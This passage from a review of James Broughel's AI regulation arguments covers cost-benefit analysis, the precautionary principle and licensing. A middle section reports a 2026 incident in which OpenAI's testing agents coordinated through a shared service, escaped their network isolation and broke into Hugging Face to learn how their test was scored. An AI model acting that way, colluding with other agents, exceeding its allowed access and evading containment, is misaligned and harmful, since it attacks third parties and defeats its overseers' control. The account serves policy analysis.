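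Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Apart from these columns and the report "Rules for Robots", Broughel appears to have written little about AI, and critics have not replied to him at any length. Colleagues have set out his institutes' later positions. *An America First Federal AI Framework*, by Mahmood and Burtell of the America First Policy Institute, calls Biden's order "burdensome" and praises its revocation. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, CEI's Wayne Crews welcomes Trump's refusal to license AI models but worries about a growing government role in deciding which count as "frontier" models.

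### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left messages for one another in a shared software service and used it to get online. They then entered Hugging Face's systems using exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

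OpenAI had the resources and expertise that Broughel had in mind. It had also built safeguards that would probably have helped, but it had not applied them to this test. When the company later ran similar tests with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, attempts to compromise its infrastructure were more than 100 times rarer. By August, it was using a version of its system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning that would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

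People missed warnings as well. One OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. But the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize how important these were, and testing resumed. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

The incident undermines Broughel's assumption that a company able to take precautions will take them. Reputation gives a company a strong reason to protect the products its customers use, but a weaker one to protect internal tests that outsiders never see. The incident also involved unintended consequences, the kind of risk he considered less pressing. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become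 more capable.

However, he was comparing leading companies with unknown ones, and the break-in shows only that a leading company can be dangerous. A secretive developer might well have behaved worse than OpenAI, which published a detailed account, let outside investigators read more than a thousand transcripts and paused part of its training.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, criticise the reasoning behind such comparisons. They recount that OpenAI's founders started the company because they did not trust Google to develop AI safely. If every developer believes its rivals are worse, each has a reason to hurry, even when all would prefer to slow down. A law that bound every American company would remove that pressure among them, but Broughel's argument is strongest on China, which the law would not bind.

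The incident also gives some support to his fear of hostile developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew who was responsible, says that usage policies constrained its staff but not the attacker. The staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. They then used GLM-5.2, which Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) identifies as a Chinese-built model. Restrictions on law-abiding users can therefore help an attacker, as Broughel had warned, although the AI companies had chosen these restrictions themselves. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon, and warns that people may use them for deliberate attacks. Better safeguards at OpenAI would not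 stop someone who trains or adapts a model elsewhere.

But they need not slow OpenAI down much either. The company now requires monitoring of the agents' reasoning in all tests of this kind on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in. A law requiring the same monitoring before July would have given a hostile rival little chance to catch up. The break-in itself slowed the company more. At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

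## The report "Rules for Robots"

*Rules for Robots*, a twenty-page report that CEI published in autumn 2023, applies the federal government's method for judging regulations to AI. Broughel finished it before President Biden signed his executive order on AI, when two senators were proposing a licensing body and others wanted a pause in research. He complains that hardly any of these people had shown that a problem existed or that their remedy would work. He calls this "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rulemaking, a phrase from William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency.

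Broughel lists twelve kinds of risk, from stolen data and biased hiring software to autonomous weapons and human extinction. He argues that many are old problems and that agencies can often deal with them under existing laws. A rule that suits driverless cars would make no sense for military drones, so he wants officials to judge each use of AI separately. He suggests they might start with the government's own potential to abuse the technology.

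### The four steps

Broughel takes his procedure from Executive Order 12866 and the 2003 version of Circular A-4, and he wants both Congress and the agencies to follow it.

In "Rules for Robots," officials begin by showing that a problem exists. They need evidence that it is severe or widespread, and a tested explanation of its cause. Suppose a facial recognition system often misidentifies people of one race. Auditors could correct its mistakes by hand, but Broughel compares this to mopping the floor under a leaking roof. If the system learned from too few pictures of those people, better data would address the cause.

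Next, officials define the outcome they want in measurable terms and choose the data that will track it. They then list the alternatives, including doing nothing, and rank them using one or more of cost-benefit analysis, risk-risk analysis and cost-effectiveness analysis. Broughel offers his own pandemic studies as models for the first two. Cost-effectiveness analysis compares what each option costs per unit of an agreed result, such as one fraud prevented. He thinks this can suit existential risks, because people already agree on the aim.

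Broughel uses the safety of driverless cars to show how to list alternatives, and gives nine options. The government could do nothing. It could encourage the industry to form a body that enforces standards, to follow voluntary testing guidelines or to keep its own database of incidents. It could set up a federal database, or write laws on who is liable for accidents. Or it could regulate the cars directly, by requiring tests before deployment, setting minimum performance standards or enforcing maintenance and upgrade schedules. Broughel warns that an agency might study several versions of mandatory testing and believe it had considered a wide range of alternatives.

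He doesn't carry the example through the other steps, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people per 100 million miles and a new driverless fleet would injure 60. Many of the fleet's victims are pedestrians whom the sensors miss at night, and the makers have little reason to fix this because pedestrians are not their customers. The government wants to reduce the fleet's figure to 50 and will track it through crash reports.

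Mandatory testing would lead to better sensors, but it would keep the fleet of self-driving cars off the road for a year. If the fleet would have driven 500 million miles in that time, human drivers cover those miles instead and injure 200 more people than the fleet would have. The better sensors then prevent 50 injuries a year, so the rule takes four years to make up for the delay. A liability law that led to the same improvement without the delay would be a better choice. If the cars were more dangerous than human drivers, however, the delay would prevent injuries.

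Broughel prefers disclosure rules to direct controls, but he treats disclosure as a remedy that officials may choose only after they have proved that a problem exists. This sequence creates a difficulty because officials cannot prove the problem without crash reports, and companies might not publish those unless a rule requires it. The federal road safety agency has required crash reports since 2021. The 2023 order's reporting requirement, which Broughel opposed, would have supplied some of the evidence he demands.

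### Prevention and resilience

Broughel thinks ordinary cost-benefit analysis can mislead when the risk is existential, because even a small chance of saving humanity seems to justify almost any cost. He therefore adds a separate scheme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of activities. He adapts it from Fred Smith, the founder of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, who wrote the conclusion to the institute's *The Costs of Kyoto*, a book about the 1997 climate treaty.

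Under the scheme, officials first consider whether AGI is scientifically feasible, whether the risk would be existential, moderate or benign, and whether policy could solve the problem at a reasonable cost. They then choose between two kinds of insurance. Prevention means top-down restriction, such as bans and licences, while resilience means relying on markets and wealth to cope with whatever harm occurs.

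The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* traces the distinction to the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who used the word "anticipation" for prevention. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky argued that learning from error and recovering is usually the better strategy, but he agreed that society should sometimes prevent harm on a large scale.

The first two columns below give Broughel's eight scenarios and his verdict on each. The other three hold invented figures that test his conclusion.

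| Scenario | Broughel's verdict | Probability | Net gain from prevention | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is not feasible | Resilience | 30% | −$2 trillion | −$0.60 trillion |
| Existential risk, no policy works | Resilience | 2% | −$2 trillion | −$0.04 trillion |
| Existential risk, policy works at high cost | Either | 2% | $100 trillion | $2.00 trillion |
| Existential risk, policy works at low cost | Either | 1% | $100 trillion | $1.00 trillion |
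| Moderate risk, no policy works | Resilience | 10% | −$2 trillion | −$0.20 trillion |
| Moderate risk, policy works at high cost | Either | 15% | $0 | $0 |
| Moderate risk, policy works at low cost | Either | 10% | $0 | $0 |
| AGI is benign | Resilience | 30% | −$2 trillion | −$0.60 trillion |
| Total | | 100% | | $1.56 trillion |

Broughel rates resilience best in four of his table's eight rows and never rates prevention best outright. He concludes that resilience should be the default, though he says the best choice depends on the problem.

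Counting rows treats every scenario as equally likely and equally important. In the invented figures, prevention wastes $2 trillion wherever Broughel prefers resilience, and it gains $100 trillion where it averts an existential catastrophe. That is roughly a year of the world's output, a very low value to put on human survival. Resilience is the better choice in scenarios with a combined probability of 72 per cent, and prevention in scenarios with only 3 per cent, yet prevention comes out ahead on average. If the 3 per cent fell below about 1.5 per cent, and benign AGI became that much more likely, resilience would win. (A 30 per cent chance that AGI is impossible was a defensible guess in 2023. It would be much too high now.)

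The count also depends on how many levels Broughel divides the cost of policy into. He uses two, high and low. With one level, resilience would be the preferred approach in four of six rows, and with five levels, in four of fourteen.

He assumes the verdict "either," which is hardest to accept where policy could remove an existential risk cheaply. He defends this assumption by arguing that restrictions can empower bad actors. But a ban that empowered them would not have solved the problem, so it belongs in the row where no policy works.

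The bad-actors argument still supports his default better than the row count does. Resilience would win overall if bans backfired often enough to bring prevention's average gain below $48 trillion in the two existential rows where it is now $100 trillion. Broughel would need to estimate how often bans backfire to show this, but he does not try. Wealth also cannot help anyone recover from extinction, and he acknowledges that society may get only one chance to respond to such a risk.

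Smith's own method was closer to the calculation in the table. In his 1997 *Testimony before the Subcommittee on Energy and Environment, House Committee on Science*, he proposed estimating the likelihood and cost of two mistakes, ignoring a real danger and acting on a false alarm. Broughel agrees that officials must weigh the two strategies' risks against each other, but he uses the count to support his default.

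Smith's results are a reason to be cautious about the method. He told Congress, wrongly, that it was highly likely that people were not significantly affecting the climate, in which case there was little reason to discuss the matter further. Broughel says only that the science was once unclear, and that the United States roughly met its Kyoto target without joining the treaty. In fact, the target was 7 per cent below the 1990 level, and American emissions in 2012 were about 5 per cent above that level.

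### The precautionary principle

Broughel calls the precautionary principle incoherent, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and others had before him. Taking a precaution means giving up benefits, which may include the lives a new technology would have saved, so "better safe than sorry" gives no guidance when both acting and waiting are dangerous. His example is golden rice, which scientists engineered to produce beta-carotene as a remedy for vitamin A deficiency. He cites estimates that regulatory setbacks delayed it by as much as ten years and blames the delay for countless deaths in poor countries.

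This is a good objection to strong versions of the principle. The Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in 1998, places the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity and does not mention costs. Some campaigners would go further and forbid an activity until science shows that it will do no damage. But the Rio Declaration of 1992 only bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. This weak version allows governments to consider opportunity cost.

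A simple rule shows how. Let p be the probability that a technology is dangerous, H the harm that a restriction would avert if it is, and B the benefit that the restriction would destroy if it is safe. The restriction is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, or

p > B / (H + B)

If the benefit of golden rice was nine times the possible harm, officials should have restricted it only if they were more than 90 per cent sure it was dangerous. If a technology's possible harm is 99 times its benefit, a probability of danger above 1 per cent is enough to justify restricting it.

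Broughel makes a similar concession but sets a higher threshold. He accepts the most stringent oversight when a harm is "fairly likely" as well as devastating and irreversible, whereas the rule above does not require a very large harm to be likely. He thinks the law could reasonably restrict access to software that would probably give people easy ways to produce dangerous pathogens. He also writes that extreme solutions can sometimes make sense against existential risks.

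In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *It's time to bring reason to emotional AI debates*, a summary of the report, Broughel writes that the burden of proof must lie with those who want top-down regulation. This is the reverse of the Wingspread Statement's position. Assigning the burden to either side decides uncertain cases in advance, and nearly every case involving AGI is uncertain.

The law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue the opposite in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They say that AI's benefits are as uncertain as its dangers, and that when nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, governments may follow what economists call the maximin rule and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. They too cite Sunstein for support, because he had suggested recasting the precautionary principle as an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for such cases.

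Arbel and his co-authors give several answers to the objection that caution would forfeit enormous benefits. Regulation need not mean a ban, and some of the expected gains also bring harms, as when automation creates wealth by displacing workers. Human existence is already valuable, and people will keep inventing things without extremely capable AI. A government could relax its rules if it needed AI against an asteroid or a pandemic. They also see a moral duty to err on the side of caution, particularly since later generations could still decide to speed up.

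The point about later generations is the most persuasive, because extinction, unlike most delays, is irreversible. But Broughel's argument about bad actors is a problem for the maximin rule. If restriction could also lead to extinction, because a hostile developer develops advanced AI first, both policies have the same worst outcome and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. Governments would still have to estimate probabilities.

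### Pascal's mugging

Broughel also criticizes an argument that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, which holds that if extinction is bad enough, any cost is worth paying for even a tiny reduction in its probability. Suppose extinction would prevent ten quadrillion future lives. A measure that cut the risk by one in a billion would then save ten million lives on average. At $10 million each, those lives would be worth $100 trillion, so the measure would pass a cost-benefit test even if it cost most of a year's world output.

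Broughel would look beyond the cost-benefit calculation and require supporters of a measure to show empirically that the danger exists and prove that the remedy will work. He expects most such arguments to fail this test, but accepts that a risk that passes it may deserve substantial resources.

That works well against invented dangers, since anyone can make up a catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion chance. It works less well against a risk that informed people put at several per cent, because the case for taking such a risk seriously does not depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss. It is also impossible to demonstrate extinction empirically in advance. The available evidence is indirect, such as tests of what models can do and smaller failures of control, and Broughel does not say how much of it would be enough.

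He is also less demanding of his own predictions. He calls it "obvious" that hasty regulation would probably cause the United States to fall behind in AI, but he doesn't estimate how far or how soon. Under his first step, that claim needs evidence just as the claims of the people he criticises do.

### His verdicts on the proposals of 2023

Broughel was most encouraged by nonbinding measures: companies' own safety principles, federal guidance on managing risk, and the commitments that leading developers made to the White House in July 2023. But he found even these vague, because they did not specify what kind of testing companies would do or what would count as safe.

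He rejected the six-month pause, which the leading companies did not adopt, as a misguided use of the precautionary principle. He objected that the open letter treated computing power as a measure of danger without evidence, and he soon made the same objection to the executive order. He also pointed out that Elon Musk had signed the letter and then launched an AI company, which casts doubt on Musk's sincerity but not on the case for a pause.

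Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Broughel answered that the nuclear agency has a mixed record, as Iran and North Korea show. But his own third step calls for comparing a policy with doing nothing, and more countries might have built nuclear weapons without inspections.

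He also saw little need for a national commission on AI and preferred to deal with risks as they emerged. He conceded that this might not work for existential risks, but presumed that there would be early signs. OpenAI had such signs before the Hugging Face break-in but misjudged them.

Broughel was more worried about licensing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted an independent body to license advanced AI, and Microsoft also supported licensing. Broughel feared regulatory capture, in which powerful companies shape the rules to keep out rivals, and expected open-source developers to suffer most. His evidence comes largely from occupational licences, which restrict competition and often do little for quality. That is a weak comparison, because a licence for the most powerful models would apply to a few companies whose mistakes could harm millions of people. Drug approval is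 a closer comparison, and although it also causes harmful delays, it keeps some dangerous products off the market.

In his summary of the report, Broughel says that limits on large models hold back companies such as Google and may help malicious developers, while licences and audits protect large companies from smaller rivals. This distinction partly reconciles his complaint that regulation weakens the leading companies with his complaint that it entrenches them. He would consider a licensing scheme only under certain conditions, most of which legislators could meet: its supporters would have to show how it would succeed, make allowances for small firms and open-source projects, and make it easy to repeal, for example through an expiry date.

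Arbel and colleagues favour licensing because they expect lawsuits and penalties to come too late. They want regulators to examine a system's design, training and testing as well as its release. They cite an OpenAI experiment in which a programming error reversed the training signal, so the model learned to produce the worst possible text while the researchers slept. Official approval beforehand would probably not have caught that error, but a requirement to monitor training might have.

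Broughel expected the European Union's draft AI Act to be expensive. He thought it might require licences for open-source models, and that requiring companies to summarise the copyrighted material used in training might drive the leading ones out of Europe. He was also sceptical of the act's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under official supervision, because he saw them as a remedy for excessive regulation and a poor starting point where there was no regulation yet. The EU adopted the act in 2024 with the sandboxes and the summary requirement, and the leading companies stayed in Europe.

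The American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, explains in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) that the act requires testing and approval before high-risk applications go on the market. The act does not require a licence to develop a general-purpose model.

The United States had no general licensing or pre-release approval system for AI in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a Transformer article from that month, describes three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None of the three had become law. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
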